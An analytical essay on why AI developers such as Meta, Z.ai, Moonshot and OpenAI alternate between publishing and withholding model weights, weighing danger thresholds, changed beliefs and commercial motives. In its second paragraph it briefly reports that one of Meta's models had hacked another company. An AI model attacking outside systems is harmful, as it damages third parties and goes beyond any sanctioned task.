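Meta returned to open weights in August 2026 with the small Muse Glimmer, but promised to open only "a version" of the larger Muse Spark 1.2. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) describes that promise more loosely, as a way for developers to access the model. The original Muse Spark models stayed closed.

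Good news about safety does not easily explain Meta's return to open weights. Between Zuckerberg's two essays, AI became much better at hacking, and Chan and Ortutay report that one of Meta's own models had recently hacked another company. A fixed danger threshold could still explain the release of Glimmer, if Glimmer fell below it. Or Zuckerberg may have decided that monopoly was the bigger danger. He told Axios that he worried more about centralisation than about any of the specific risks others were discussing. Such a decision would be a real change of mind, but it would also suit Meta, which was trying to catch up.

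Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future thinks Zuckerberg is right that open-source AI is important. But he told Chan and Ortutay that if everyone used systems designed by Meta, only Meta would benefit, even if those systems were fully open.

### Z.ai, before and after GLM-5.3

The Chinese company Z.ai publishes its best-known models. In defending the release of GLM-5.3, it argues that small security teams should have advanced tools too. Z.ai is therefore citing the model's power as a reason to release it, which goes further than claiming the model is harmless.

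Z.ai's two-week delay and risk framework show that it became more careful as its models improved, but it still published GLM-5.3. Like Meta, it has a commercial reason to publish, because a company whose models trail Claude and GPT can attract users by giving away its weights.

Moonshot's motives are less clear. It offered Kimi K3.1 Pro only through its own service for weeks, perhaps to give defenders time to prepare, or perhaps to collect subscriptions before other companies could host the model.

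### Danger, evidence or business

These histories have three plausible explanations. The developers may always have meant to stop publishing once their models became dangerous enough. They may have changed their minds as they learned more. Or they may publish when they are behind their competitors and withhold when they are ahead.

OpenAI's early emails are strong evidence that its founders believed in some kind of danger threshold, but the founders never said where it was. The phrase "As we get closer to building AI" could justify closing a model in 2019 or in 2029. The contract with Microsoft and the Stanford remarks suggest that OpenAI closed its models before it thought they had become very dangerous. The later release of GPT-2 looks more like a change of mind based on evidence. Altman's remark about being on the wrong side of history might too, although he learned as much about competition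 as about danger from DeepSeek's success.

Commercial position probably best explains the timing of these changes, above all at Meta. OpenAI's behaviour is harder to explain this way, because it was still a leader when it published GPT-OSS, and it signed a letter defending models that compete with its own. People who favour the commercial explanation can answer that GPT-OSS was weaker than the models OpenAI sold, and that the company feared regulation more than competition. They may be right, but if OpenAI had refused to sign, they would have said it was protecting its sales. Since their explanation fits either decision, the fact that OpenAI signed is only weak evidence for it.

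Outsiders struggle to tell whether a developer withholds a model for safety or for profit, because both motives usually favour the same decision. Publishing a model far ahead of anything available to the public adds the most risk and also gives up the most money. To tell the motives apart, outsiders need cases where safety and profit favour different decisions.

Old models would provide an easy test of whether a developer withholds weights only because of danger. The weights of GPT-4 would now add almost nothing to what a criminal can download, so a company that had withheld them only for that reason could publish them, though it might still worry about lawsuits over the training data. A developer in Z.ai's position could provide better evidence by withholding a model that failed a biological safety test, even though publishing it would have won many users. Meta could provide such evidence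 by building the leading model and publishing it after outside evaluators found it safe. These tests would be more convincing if the developers wrote down their limits beforehand, since a developer could otherwise easily set a danger threshold just low enough to justify withholding a profitable new model.

### Why motives don't settle the argument

Even if every company acted for money, the case for open release wouldn't necessarily contradict itself, because the charge of inconsistency is about beliefs held at the same time. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug when her patient becomes pregnant may have believed all along that it was safe for most people but dangerous in pregnancy. Likewise, a developer can believe that weak models should be open and very strong ones closed, and act differently in 2019 and 2023 without changing that belief. A developer who does change it has been wrong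 at least once, but doesn't hold both views at the same time.

A speaker's interest in an argument doesn't affect whether it is sound, so anyone who wants to refute it has to find a false premise or a bad inference. Sutskever's case for becoming less open summarized one by Alexander, a blogger with no AI company to protect. Jeremy Howard had presented much of Zuckerberg's case for spreading power three years before Zuckerberg's essay.

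A company's financial interest matters much more when people have to take its word for a claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company selling closed models has a 90% chance of warning about open models if they are dangerous, and a 60% chance if they aren't, because the warning helps its sales. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that open models were dangerous should raise that estimate to only 60% after hearing the warning. If an independent laboratory has a 90% chance of giving the warning when open models are dangerous and a 10% chance when they aren't, its warning should raise the same person's estimate to 90%.

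Developers' motives also matter to anyone who wants open release to keep power from concentrating. If companies publish their weights only while they are behind, the leading company, whose power advocates of release most want to limit, will keep its best model closed. Someone persuaded by Zuckerberg's argument therefore has reason to want Meta to make a binding commitment to keep publishing its weights before it takes the lead.
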